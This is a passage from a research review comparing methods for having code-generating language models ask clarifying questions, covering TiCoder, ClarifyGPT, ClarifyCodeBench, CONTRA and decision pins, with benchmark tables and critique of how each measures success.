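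The two TiCoder papers also report different results for the same model. With five approve/reject answers, code-davinci-002 reached 84.47% on HumanEval and 85.94% on MBPP in the 2022 paper, but 74.37% and 81.97% in the 2024 paper. Its accuracy without questions is nearly the same in both, so the difference must arise in the tests or the ranking. The 2024 version may have lacked the step that adds a new test for every output the programs return, since the 2024 paper does not describe it. When Lahiri and colleagues switched this step off, accuracy fell by 4.1 points on MBPP and 4.5 on HumanEval, which would account for all of the difference between the papers on MBPP and a little under half of it on HumanEval.

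### Better questions or richer answers

TiCoder's results combine the effects of choosing a good question and getting an informative answer. Kobalczyk and colleagues separated these effects by comparing "binary" questions with "open" ones, each asked in two ways. The model either wrote one question and asked it, or wrote five and asked the one with the highest expected information gain.

An "open" question in this experiment is an input to the function, and the simulated user replies with the reference solution's output. A binary question is a proposed test, which the user approves or rejects. No questions or answers were written in prose, so the experiment is not evidence for or against free-form questions.

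The researchers used 48 tasks from HumanEval and 47 from APPS, a benchmark of harder problems from programming competitions. The model writes new programs after each answer, so the first batch does not limit the score as it does for TiCoder. The score is the percentage of new programs that pass the hidden tests.

| After four questions | Approve/reject, one question written | Approve/reject, best of five | Output, one question written | Output, best of five |
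|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, GPT-4o-mini | 62.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 87.2 |
| APPS, GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini | 79.6 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.8 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 85.0 |

On APPS with GPT-4o-mini, a single well-chosen question that asks for the output raises accuracy from about 36% to 68.0%, more than four unselected approve/reject questions do. Choosing the question well and asking for the output each add about 12 points, and together they add 24. The gain from asking for the output fits the theory that an output answer gives more information when a function can return many different values.

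The advantage is much less clear on HumanEval. With GPT-3.5-turbo, well-chosen output questions lead after one answer (74.4% against 66.8%), but well-chosen approve/reject questions catch up by the fourth. With GPT-4o-mini, all four methods end within about 4 points of each other. The standard errors are around 2 points, so the smaller differences could be noise.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from resolving ambiguity. Kobalczyk and colleagues selected tasks that the models did not already solve nearly every time, and they acknowledge that a model can fail such a task because it is hard, not because the request is vague. A worked example in the prompt can then help the model find a solution even if it reveals nothing new about what the user wants. TiCoder's results have the same problem. If a candidate program has an ordinary bug, such as stopping one element too early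 in a list, the user's answer can rule that program out and raise the score just as settling a real ambiguity would. None of these benchmarks separates the two effects, so a 20-point gain in accuracy can't be attributed entirely to clarifying what the user wants.

### Finding the right question and still writing the wrong code

A smaller experiment does separate finding an ambiguity from resolving it in code. Nandan and Kumar (2025) describe ARHF, a system for beginners' programming exercises, in *Ambiguity Resolution with Human Feedback for Code Writing Tasks*. They first had models such as GPT-4o write general clarifying questions. They found these questions poor, though they give no measurements, and turned to concrete examples instead.

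In ARHF, the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B writes a single program and suggests inputs on which the request might be ambiguous. CrossHair, a tool that analyses the possible paths through a program, adds more inputs, many of them edge cases. ARHF runs the program on all these inputs and shows each result as a doctest, an example call in a function's documentation with the value it should return. The user accepts each doctest, or rejects it and enters the correct output. The model then rewrites the program to fit the user's answers.

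One exercise asks for the index of the smallest digit in a string and doesn't say what to return if there are no digits. The model usually chooses −1. A user who wants the string's length instead would change the output for `""` to 0 and the output for `"abcde"` to 5, and the model has to work out the rule from these two corrections.

Nandan and Kumar wrote out all the readings they considered reasonable for six exercises and checked whether the inputs distinguished the intended reading from the others. The inputs always did for the three exercises with two to four readings each. For the other three, which had sixteen readings each, the inputs ruled out between 94% and 99.7% of the wrong readings on average.

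The final programs were often right, but two failures stood out. One exercise says "Count the number of digits in n" and gives the example that 123 has 3 digits. When the intended meaning was the number of different digits, the inputs exposed the ambiguity in all 25 runs, and the corrected doctests ruled out counting every digit, including repeats. The model still wrote a program that counted every digit each time. ARHF can run the new program on the doctests and try again, but the researchers did not use this feature in the experiment. TiCoder avoids this failure because it discards any program that contradicts the user's answers.

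The other exercise is "Find the first vowel in s". The intended meaning was the first vowel in alphabetical order, so `"education"` should give `"a"`, not `"e"`. None of the 100 runs produced a correct program, and 95 followed the more natural reading, returning the vowel nearest the start of the string. Only 12% of runs included an input that distinguishes the two readings. Yet the inputs for this exercise ruled out 94% of wrong readings on average. That average counts all fifteen wrong readings equally, including many that the model would never have adopted, so it can be high even when the inputs fail to rule out the one that mattered.

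Six exercises are too few to estimate how often this happens in general, but they show that final accuracy can be zero even when the rate of distinguishing inputs is high.

### What has happened since

The newest model in these experiments, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, dates from 2024, and OpenAI withdrew public access to code-davinci-002 in March 2023. No one appears to have published a rerun of TiCoder's benchmark experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. *Intent Formalization* (2026) presents TiCoder as an example of a wider research programme but relies on the earlier study's results. *TICoder* (2026) is a different system with almost the same name. It uses tests to plan code for whole repositories, so its reported improvements are not evidence about the interactive method.

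A rerun on the same tasks might not be very informative. The room for improvement (the difference between pass@1 and pass@100) was already shrinking in the 2024 results. On HumanEval it was 61 points for code-davinci-002 and 28 for GPT-4-32k. Both benchmarks have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on the reference solutions, which would effectively give them the simulated user's intent in advance. A fair test would need new tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests and a separate count of ordinary bugs.

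### What perfect answers leave out

Since the simulated user answers instantly, these experiments treat every question as requiring the same effort. Kobalczyk and colleagues score a question by its expected information gain minus the expected cost of getting an answer. They suggest that this cost could depend on the length of the question or answer, but they set it to a constant in their experiments. Typing out a long list is then penalized no more than saying yes, so asking users for outputs looks better than it would if the score accounted for their effort. The score also leaves out computation, although choosing the best of five questions requires several extra calls to the model.

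A related problem is how often to interrupt the user. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) suggests comparing a few targeted questions with approval of every test, to weigh the interruptions against the remaining errors. Runs with a simulated user can measure those errors, but not how much the interruptions would annoy a real user.

The simulated user is also never wrong. Fakhoury and colleagues call their results an upper bound for this reason, and the programmers in their own study did make mistakes. Even a low error rate could change the ranking of the two forms of answer. Suppose approve/reject answers are always right, the user types five outputs per task, and any wrong output makes the task fail because TiCoder removes the correct programs. For GPT-4-32k on HumanEval, an error rate below one output in a hundred would then be enough to erase the 3-point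 advantage of output answers. For CodeGen2.5-7B, erasing the 16-point advantage would take about one wrong output in twenty. Kobalczyk and colleagues also leave out wrong answers and "I don't know", which they treat as unpredictable noise.

*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) makes a more basic objection. It groups TiCoder with methods that need a trusted source of correct answers, which programmers usually don't have. The objection is strongest for the benchmark experiments, where a finished, correct program already exists. A real user often has only a rough idea of the program but may still recognise a wrong output.

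Finally, some of what users want doesn't show up in a function's outputs. They may want code that is easy to read, runs fast enough on large files or avoids a certain library. They may also realise halfway through that they asked for the wrong function. A reference solution only turns inputs into outputs, so it can't capture any of this. It also can't answer free-form questions, so none of these experiments could compare such questions with proposed tests on the same task.

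## Benchmarks of questions asked in prose

Researchers who study free-form questions need something other than a reference solution to simulate the user. They also need a way to tell useful questions from useless ones, and their several methods give very different impressions of how well models ask questions.

### Questions about library calls

CodeClarQA is an early dataset of clarifying questions for code. In *Python Code Generation by Asking Clarification Questions*, Li, Mesgar and colleagues (2022) built it from 19,368 pieces of data-science code, each paired with a short description. Their software lists the main library calls in each piece of code and compares the documentation of each call with the description. If the two have little in common, it treats the call as missing from the description and uses a template to write a question such as "Do you want to call anything related to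 'predict'? If yes, which one?" It then takes the answer from the code.

Li and colleagues compare the text of the generated code with the original, without running the code. They use BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words, and count exact matches. When a small model called PLBART gets all the questions and their answers, its BLEU score rises from 24.63 to 38.91 and exact matches from 12.00% to 18.03%. However, the answers contain names from the target code, which the researchers acknowledge leaks part of the solution.

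The gain disappears when the system has to choose its own questions. The best ranking model places only about 26% of the right questions among its top five, and PLBART then matches the original code exactly in 7.92% of cases, fewer than with no questions. One reason is that the training data for this version of PLBART included an answer to every question, so the model had not learned to handle missing answers.

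### From a distinguishing input to a sentence

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) bases its questions on how programs behave when run. The first half of its method is close to TiCoder. A model writes some inputs for the requested function, and ClarifyGPT makes many more by changing these slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating part of a string. The model also writes several programs, and ClarifyGPT runs them all on the inputs. If the outputs always agree, it treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. If they disagree on some input, it has found a distinguishing input.

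TiCoder would show that input to the user, but ClarifyGPT discards it. It groups the programs by their outputs, gives the model one program from each group, and prompts it to identify what the request leaves unspecified and write questions about it. For a request to "sort a list of elements", the model writes, "Should the sorting be in ascending or descending order?" TiCoder might have asked whether `[3, 1, 2]` should become `[1, 2, 3]`. Either question settles the sort order, but the prose question mentions the order explicitly, while a user looking at the test has to notice that the order is in question.

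ClarifyGPT then adds the question and the reply to the request, and the model writes a new program. ClarifyGPT can therefore produce a correct program even if none of the first batch was correct, which TiCoder can't do. But it doesn't check that the new program is consistent with the user's reply.

In its main experiment, ClarifyGPT judged 140 of 427 MBPP tasks ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people with at least three years of Python experience answered them, and GPT-4's pass@1 rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. When a language model simulated the user instead, pass@1 rose to 78.69%.

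In both cases, whoever answered could see the benchmark's tests. The participants worked out the intent from about three examples and put it into words, which is probably easier than answering questions about a half-formed idea of their own. A reply in prose can also pass on details from the tests that the question didn't ask about. There is some evidence that the replies did more than repeat the tests, because the gain was almost as large (from 51.52% to 60.19%) on MBPP-ET, which grades the same tasks with about 100 tests each, most of which the participants presumably never saw.

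The benefit also depends on the worked examples in ClarifyGPT's prompts. GPT-4's average over four test sets rises from 68.02% to 75.75% with three examples per prompt, but only to 68.59% with none. Mu and colleagues explain that a model struggles to write targeted questions without examples to imitate. Their examples came from the first three tasks of each benchmark, so they were unusually close to the tasks that followed.

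### A benchmark with an answer key for questions

ClarifyGPT's score doesn't show whether a wrong program results from a bad question or bad coding. To separate the two, *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists in advance the questions a model ought to ask.

Fang and colleagues started with problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems with detailed descriptions. Two PhD students deleted one to three pieces of information from each problem and added nothing. For each deletion, they wrote a gold question, which asks for the missing information, and took the answer from the deleted text. They checked each other's work and discussed disagreements. The result is 419 underspecified tasks, of which 199 have one ambiguous point, 169 have two and 51 have three. One task says "Output the square of A + B", which Fang and colleagues read as either (A + B)²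 or A² + B.

At each turn, the model being tested must either ask one question or return its final code. GPT-4o judges whether the question matches one of the gold questions. If it does, the tested model receives the stored answer. Otherwise, the tested model receives a standard reply that there is no ambiguity on that point. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's judgments agreed closely with those of human raters (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

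The main score is the Turn-discounted Key Question Rate (TKQR), which rewards models for asking gold questions early. A gold question asked at turn i is worth 1/log₂(i + 1) points, which is 1 point at the first turn, 0.63 at the second and 0.5 at the third. TKQR divides the model's total by the best possible total. If a task has two gold questions and the model asks one irrelevant question first and then both gold questions, it earns 1.13 of a possible 1.63 points, for a TKQR of 0.69.

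The best possible total is calculated over only as many turns as the model spent asking questions, so a model that asks one of the two gold questions and then stops gets a perfect TKQR of 1, even though it missed half the information it needed. A second score, Optimal Round Adherence, penalises models for stopping too early or too late, but does not depend on what the questions are about.

| Model | Questions per task | TKQR | pass@1 after asking | pass@1 with the full request |
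|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 27.2 | 35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 38.2 | 48.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 34.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 29.8 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 39.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 27.7 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 41.1 | 52.5 |

The tasks need 1.65 questions on average. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash asks that many, but many of its questions are irrelevant. Every model's code scores 7.8 to 19.8 percentage points lower when the model asks its own questions than when it is given the full request.

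Skill at asking questions seems largely separate from skill at coding. Across the seven rows, the correlation between TKQR and pass@1 on full requests is about −0.2, which is negligible with so few rows. Extra reasoning slightly raises Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on full requests, but the model asks even fewer questions and does worse on underspecified requests. Asking may still affect how far pass@1 falls when a request is vague, since Qwen3-235B-A22B has the lowest TKQR and the largest drop.

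Performance falls quickly as the number of ambiguous points in a task grows. With one, DeepSeek-V3.2 asks the right question 30% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 27%. With two, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, asks both questions on only 8% of tasks. With three, almost no model ever asks all the questions. Much of this drop would occur even if models found each point independently. A model with a 0.27 probability of finding each point would find both of two points 7% of the time and all of three 2% of the time. Fang and colleagues instead attribute the drop to a failure to sustain clarification over several steps. Either way, missing one point can make the final program wrong.

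How often models ask also varies with the type of ambiguity. Three models asked every time a rule on numerical precision was missing, but no model asked more than 12.5% of the time about a missing comparison rule, such as how to break ties. These types are probably rare in the benchmark, so the percentages may be based on only a few tasks.

Some of the gold questions may also be unnecessary. In one of the paper's examples of failure, a program must process up to 100 queries on a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0. A query either adds a card or removes the top one. The annotators deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has at least one card, but this follows from the remaining text, since 100 queries cannot remove more than 100 cards. The model's program crashed because it started with an empty stack, contrary to the request. In another example, the phrase "shortest palindrome" remains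 in the request after the deletion, but the model ignores the word "shortest". A careful reader would not need to ask a question in either case, yet the benchmark would count not asking as a failure. The paper doesn't show how common such cases are.

### CONTRA: checking a question before asking it

Much of the same team has since developed a method for asking better questions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, point out that ClarifyGPT's programs can disagree because one of them has a bug, even if the request is perfectly clear. On competition problems, where bugs are common, this leads to many pointless questions. CONTRA starts with questions and uses programs to check them:

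1. Discover questions. The model lists possible questions over several rounds, partly with its earlier list in view and partly from scratch. It merges duplicates and normally stops after two rounds that add nothing new.
2. Write two plausible answers to each question. For the example above, these would be "(A + B)²" and "A² + B". The answers may differ only on the point in question.
3. Drop any question that has no bearing on what the program should do, or that the request already answers. To rule that a question is already answered, the model must cite text that supports one answer and excludes the other.
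4. Generate three programs for each answer and run all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output is stable if at least two of the three programs for an answer return it.
5. Keep the question only if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input. For A = 2 and B = 3, the outputs are 25 and 7, so this question stays.
6. Ask the remaining questions one at a time, up to a limit of five. After each reply, the model picks the next question or decides to stop.

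The vote in step 4 prevents a single buggy program from creating a false disagreement. CONTRA can also expose an ambiguity that ClarifyGPT and TiCoder would miss because all the sampled programs adopt the same reading (semantic collapse). It does this by prompting the model to write programs for both answers, including the one that the model would never have produced unprompted. However, the model still has to generate the question in step 1.

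Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on ClarifyCodeBench with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared it with direct prompting, Ask-or-Assume and ClarifyGPT. Direct prompting instructs the model to ask a question or write code. Ask-or-Assume, from *Ask or Assume?* (2026) by Nicholas Edwards and Sebastian Schuster, adds a second agent that looks for missing information.

Precision is the share of a method's questions that match a new gold question, and recall is the share of gold questions that the method asks. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are. The researchers added 80 fully specified tasks, on which every question counts against precision. The table gives averages over the four models, in percent.

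| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.61 | 19.28 | 25.30 |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.02 | 23.60 | 27.32 |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.59 | 28.29 | 20.37 |
| CONTRA | 45.42 | 38.01 | 41.20 |

About five in six of ClarifyGPT's questions match no new gold question. Direct prompting often produces good questions, but too few of them. CONTRA has the highest average precision and recall, but it still misses more than 60% of the gold questions.

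Most of CONTRA's advantage seems to come from generating many questions and judging them in prose, rather than from running the programs. With GPT-5-mini, removing the program check lowers F1 from 35.36% to 32.58%, still far above the best competing method for that model (19.92%). Removing the check also raises recall, so the check discards some good questions along with the bad ones. Removing the last step, in which the model uses earlier replies to choose what to ask, lowers F1 more, to 26.69%.

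The team also compared CONTRA with two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and OpenHands. All three ran on the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, with the same limit on questions.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Clear tasks on which it asked anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20.86 | 6.26 | 9.63 | 5.00 |
| OpenHands | 14.34 | 8.42 | 10.61 | 32.50 |
| CONTRA | 19.05 | 20.73 | 19.86 | 5.00 |

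CONTRA's F1 is about twice that of either agent, and it questions users whose requests are already clear no more often than Claude Code does. But the choice of model matters as much as the method, since prompting GPT-5.5 directly gives an F1 of 24.10%, higher than CONTRA's on the smaller Qwen model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how often Claude Code asks good questions when it runs on one of Anthropic's own models.

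Better questions barely improve the final code. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA's F1 is 42.39% and ClarifyGPT's is 23.53%, but their programs pass the hidden tests on 64.63% and 64.02% of tasks. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, CONTRA passes on 57.32%, compared with 56.10% for direct prompting. These percentages fit whole numbers of tasks out of 328 but not out of 419, so the researchers probably graded a subset. If so, CONTRA's lead is two tasks with GPT-5.5 and four with Gemini. The models may often guess the right interpretation without asking, or fail for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

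Fang and colleagues have also turned CONTRA into a Claude Code plugin that works differently from the six steps above. After the agent changes code, the plugin lists the decisions that the request left open. For an unresolved decision, it can write a test that passes on the current code and fails on an alternative version. The developer can inspect this test, which provides the concrete example that ClarifyGPT discards, although only after the agent has written the code. On 40 small tasks from six Python repositories, the agent's own report omitted 116 of the 262 decisions that the plugin listed. The researchers have not yet measured whether the plugin saves developers effort.

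### Two ways of keeping score

The work on proposed tests and the work on prose questions have developed side by side, with different simulated users and different scores.

| | TiCoder | ClarifyGPT | ClarifyCodeBench and CONTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | An input with a proposed output | A question in prose | A question in prose |
| Who answers | The reference solution | A person or model that sees the tests | A stored answer, if a judge finds a match |
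| What an answer can contain | Yes, no, undefined or one output | Anything the answerer infers from the tests | The text that the annotators deleted |
| Main score | Final code | Final code | Matches with gold questions |

CONTRA's F1 of 41.20% measures the quality of a model's questions, while the roughly 80% that TiCoder reaches with GPT-4 after one or more answers measures whether the code is correct, so comparing the two doesn't show which form of question is better. For example, if the user wants (A + B)², a model that guesses this without asking gets full marks for its code and none for its questions. If a model asks about it and gets the answer but then makes a mistake in reading the input, its questions get full marks even though its code fails.

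Ask-or-Assume shows how far apart the two scores can be. Edwards and Schuster tested it on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python repositories that uses unit tests to grade each fix. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method resolved 69.40% of the issues, compared with 61.20% for a single agent that could also ask. A blog post about the study, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), reports 54.80% for an agent that could not ask and 70.40% for one given the full description. By that measure, the method makes up for nearly all the detail missing from the vague request. Yet it asks fewer than a quarter of the gold questions on ClarifyCodeBench. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and models differ, but either one alone would be misleading.

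Even studies that score final code can overstate the benefit of asking questions. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) tested clarification on larger projects, including games and websites. Models wrote better code when they first turned the initial request into a requirements document, without any reply from a user, and clarification improved the results further. A study that compares only the initial request with a clarified one would attribute both gains to the questions.

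ClarifyGPT and TiCoder are easier to compare, since both report pass@1 and appear to use the same 591 tasks from MBPP and HumanEval. With versions of GPT-4 and a simulated user, TiCoder scores higher on MBPP (83.70% after five approve/reject answers, against 78.69%), while ClarifyGPT scores higher on HumanEval (87.80%, against 79.49%). But the TiCoder researchers deleted the examples from the HumanEval requests, and ClarifyGPT's prompts seem to have kept them. Before any clarification, GPT-4 solved 78.86% of the HumanEval tasks in the ClarifyGPT experiment and 60.72% in the TiCoder experiment. ClarifyGPT's simulated user can also describe whatever the hidden tests imply, while TiCoder's gives only the answer to a test.

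A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that tries both proposed tests and prose questions on the same simulated user and the same tasks. The closest is *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026), which gives models the same rule either as tests or in words and checks whether their programs follow it. The models don't have to get the rule from a user, so this only tests how well they use information they already have.

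CONTRA produces nearly everything needed to compare prose questions with proposed tests directly. Each question it keeps is written as a sentence, with two possible answers and an input on which those answers lead to different outputs. Researchers could ask a simulated user "Do you mean (A + B)² or A² + B?" in one condition and "Should 2 and 3 give 25?" in the other, then have the same model write the program and run the same hidden tests in both. They would have to prevent the simulated user from adding anything beyond the answer, or run a separate condition that allows it.

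## Experiments on models: overlooked ambiguities and use of recorded answers

Researchers have tested two steps of the process on models alone, without users. The assistant has to notice an ambiguity before it can ask about it, and once the user has answered, the new code has to follow the answer. Sampled programs are often based on the same wrong reading, so methods that rely on differences between them miss many ambiguities. An answered test is also more reliable as a check on finished code than as an instruction in a prompt.

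### When all the programs share a misreading

TiCoder and ClarifyGPT both look for ambiguity in the differences between programs that a model writes for the same request. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how often ambiguous requests produce no such differences. In one example, an MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently writes programs that return the largest number, which for `[2, 3.5, "a"]` is 3.5, but the benchmark's tests expect the largest integer, 2.

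The study sampled up to ten programs per task from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B and ran them on the benchmark's test inputs. If all ten gave the same outputs, the task counted as a semantic collapse. The study calls a collapse detrimental if none of the programs passes the hidden tests.

With the original requests, detrimental collapse affects about 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10 to 16% of MBPP tasks and 18 to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks, depending on the model. On versions of MBPP with deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory requests, it affects 23 to 55% of tasks. The comparison between models calls for some caution because, on the incomplete requests, the paper prints identical pass rates for GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B at all four sample sizes, which suggests a copying error.

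Some of these cases have causes other than misreading. LiveCodeBench has the highest rate with the original requests, but making its requests vaguer hardly changes the rate. Its problems are difficult, so the models probably often repeat the same faulty solution to a problem they have understood. On MBPP, the rates are highest for contradictory requests, which no program can fully satisfy. GPT-4.1-mini collapses on a wrong program for 23.0% of the ambiguous requests, 32.3% of the incomplete ones and 49.7% of the contradictory ones. The rates for ambiguous and incomplete requests better indicate how often an assistant would overlook a point it should have asked about.

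Ten programs are also a small sample. If k sampled programs all behave the same, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of the next one behaving differently is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

This bound is 26% for 10 programs and 3% for 100. Larger samples reveal more. When Richter and Papadakis increased the sample from 10 programs to 25, GPT-4.1-mini's rate of detrimental collapse fell from 11.1% to 8.5% on the original MBPP requests and from 32.4% to 26.4% on LiveCodeBench. Getting the bound below 1% takes about 300 programs per task. They estimate that this would cost over $391 for one run of MBPP with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for 10 per task.

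Collapse should affect TiCoder less than these rates suggest, because TiCoder uses 100 programs per task. GPT-4-32k wrote no correct program for 12.65% of its MBPP tasks, so detrimental collapse can have affected at most that share of them.

When collapse happens, the two systems fail in different ways. ClarifyGPT finds no disagreement among the programs, treats the request as clear and returns a wrong program without asking anything. TiCoder still asks questions, but every test scores 0, so the ranking can't help it choose among them. If it happens to ask about the misread point and the user rejects the output that all the programs share, TiCoder removes every program and has nothing left to return, so the user at least learns that something is wrong.

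### Why a clarifying question can increase collapse

Richter and Papadakis also used GPT-4.1-mini to simulate ClarifyGPT's dialogue. Whenever the sampled programs disagreed, the model asked a question, and a language model that knew the intended behaviour answered it. The dialogue ended when all the programs agreed. The table shows the percentage of tasks with a detrimental collapse at each stage, and the percentage solved.

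| Requests | Collapse before any question | After one question | At the end | Solved at the start | Solved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 23.0 | 37.3 | 48.7 | 36.4 | 51.3 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.3 | 42.1 | 48.7 | 32.7 | 51.3 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 49.7 | 76.5 | 86.2 | 11.2 | 13.8 |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 11.0 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 71.4 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 31.9 | 48.4 | 73.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |

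Collapse increases in every row, and so does the share of tasks solved. Much of the increase in collapse follows from how the experiment works. A dialogue ends only when the programs agree, so by then every task has either been solved or ended in detrimental collapse, and the two final percentages add up to 100 in each row. On the ambiguous MBPP requests, the failure rate falls from 63.6% to 48.7%. But the dialogue also removes a useful warning. Before it began, the programs disagreed on many of the tasks that GPT-4.1-mini went on to fail, and that disagreement could have alerted the user.

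Richter and Papadakis offer a second explanation, which is that the model's questions can cover only differences between its own programs. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the question will be about empty lists, and the answer will bring the programs into agreement without correcting their main mistake. TiCoder's ranking has the same weakness, because a test about the empty list can split the programs evenly and so get the highest possible score.

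### Disagreement within and between models

If models don't all misread a request in the same way, using several of them might avoid collapse. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 Python tasks taken from HumanEval and BigCodeBench, whose tasks call a variety of libraries. A language model rewrote each request in four versions, one for each type of ambiguity: a word with several meanings, a sentence with several grammatical structures, a phrase with several interpretations, and a missing detail. Experts checked all four versions for 328 of the tasks.

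Each model wrote five programs per request. The conflict rate is the share of program pairs that pass different sets of tests. Two programs that fail the same tests with different outputs don't count as conflicting, so the rate understates how much the programs differ.

| Conflict rate, in percent | Clear requests | Ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval tasks, GPT-4 alone | 14.09 | 28.29 |
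| HumanEval tasks, five models together | 30.60 | 36.45 |
| BigCodeBench tasks, GPT-4 alone | 22.80 | 31.42 |
| BigCodeBench tasks, five models together | 51.04 | 57.28 |

Even when a request is ambiguous, about 70% of pairs of GPT-4 programs pass exactly the same tests. Pooling five models exposes more differences but also produces many more false alarms. On BigCodeBench, 51% of pairs conflict even when the request is clear, and ambiguity adds only 6 percentage points. If an assistant asked the user a question whenever two models disagreed, many of its questions would be about ordinary bugs. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

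Asking a model directly whether a request is ambiguous doesn't work well either. In the same study, Claude 3.5 flagged every request with a semantic ambiguity among the checked BigCodeBench tasks, but its precision was 50.3%. Since there was one clear request for each ambiguous one, it also flagged about 99% of the clear requests. Some of these may not have been perfectly clear, but warnings on nearly every request are useless for deciding when to ask.

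Orchid also shows that collapse can be a reasonable response to a request. One HumanEval task asks for the product of a number's odd digits, and the rewritten version asks for "the product of the digits". For 3526, the original task's answer is 15, but the natural reading of the rewritten version gives 180. Few programmers would guess that the user wanted only the odd digits. A user who did would still get the wrong program, and sampling more programs would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

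### Decision pins: creating the disagreement on purpose

If a model doesn't produce the other reading by itself, the assistant can ask it to. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, proposes a method for this that ends with a stored test, which he calls a decision pin. It works as follows:

1. The model lists the points that the request leaves open.
2. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs that are meant to differ only on that point, and suggests an input on which they should give different results.
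3. The assistant runs both programs on the input and keeps it only if the results differ. Otherwise, the model tries again.
4. The user sees the input and the two results and chooses one.
5. The assistant stores the name of the point, the input and the chosen result. It can include them in later prompts and run them as a test on the finished code.

One of the paper's requests is for a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius. The model might list the treatment of negative radii as an open point and write two programs, one that raises an error for a negative radius and one that uses the number as given. Both return the same volume for 3.5, but for −2 the first raises an error and the second returns −33.51, so the assistant can show −2 to the user. Someone writing an example by hand could easily choose 3.5 and leave the question unsettled.

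Unlike TiCoder, this method doesn't depend on differences that happen to arise in a sample. CONTRA is more similar, but it asks the user in prose and doesn't keep the input as a lasting record.

Mitsui built a benchmark of 40 small tasks based on MBPP. Each request leaves one chosen point open and comes with two reference programs, one for each reading. Researchers can therefore check a method by running code, without a language model to judge whether a question is relevant. An input distinguishes the two readings if the programs give different results on it.

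He first checked whether ordinary test generation would have exposed the open points. Three models wrote five test suites for each task, 600 in total, and 42.7% of the suites contained no test that distinguishes the two readings. The share ranged from 31.0% to 49.5% across models. Passing such a suite doesn't show which reading a program follows. Reviewing finished work was even less effective. When a model reviewed the request, tests and code for ten of the tasks, only 4 of 30 reviews mentioned the open point. When it reviewed the request alone, all 30 reviews found the point, but they listed a median of seven points each, so a user would have to read through several others as well.

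### How often the pins work

Mitsui tried the method with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks passed each check.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An input distinguishes the two reference programs | 37 (92.5%) | 37 (92.5%) |
| The input is on record and still distinguishes them when all errors count as the same result | 35 (87.5%) | 36 (90%) |
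| It does so because of the intended decision | 34 (85%) | 36 (90%) |

The last row is the most relevant, because the two programs can differ by accident. In one task, a reference program had a bug in extracting digits, and the results differed because of the bug rather than the decision. A user shown the two results would have chosen between a correct output and a faulty one, and this choice would have been recorded as an answer to the wrong question.

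Building the contrasting programs accounted for only a small part of the 92.5%. Listing the open points with an example input distinguished the references in 77.5% of tasks with one model and 90% with the other. Writing and running the two programs added six tasks for the first model and one for the second. In the CONTRA experiment, too, most of the benefit came from generating questions and judging them in prose.

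The user would also have to deal with questions about other points. Only 37 to 40% of the points that passed the method's own check were about the one the benchmark had left open. Some of the others may be real ambiguities too, but the experiment doesn't measure how many were worth a user's time. No users took part, so the experiment also doesn't show how well people choose between the two results.

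Mitsui then used the pins to test 703 programs that the models had written without seeing the pins. The pins and the benchmark's own test inputs agreed on which reading a program followed in 96 to 97% of cases. All 24 disagreements came from three tasks. In one, the programs had no code for negative numbers and crashed on −2. The pin's expected result was an error, so the accidental crash counted as a deliberate decision to reject negative numbers.

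These results are preliminary. Mitsui, the sole author, works independently. Claude wrote the experiment code and drafted the paper under his direction, and a Claude model also drafted the tasks. That model did not create an open point for 47 of the 125 MBPP problems he started with, so the benchmark favours ambiguities that models can recognise. The 85% and 90% figures are therefore probably too optimistic for requests from real users. Each task is also a single short function with one planned ambiguity.

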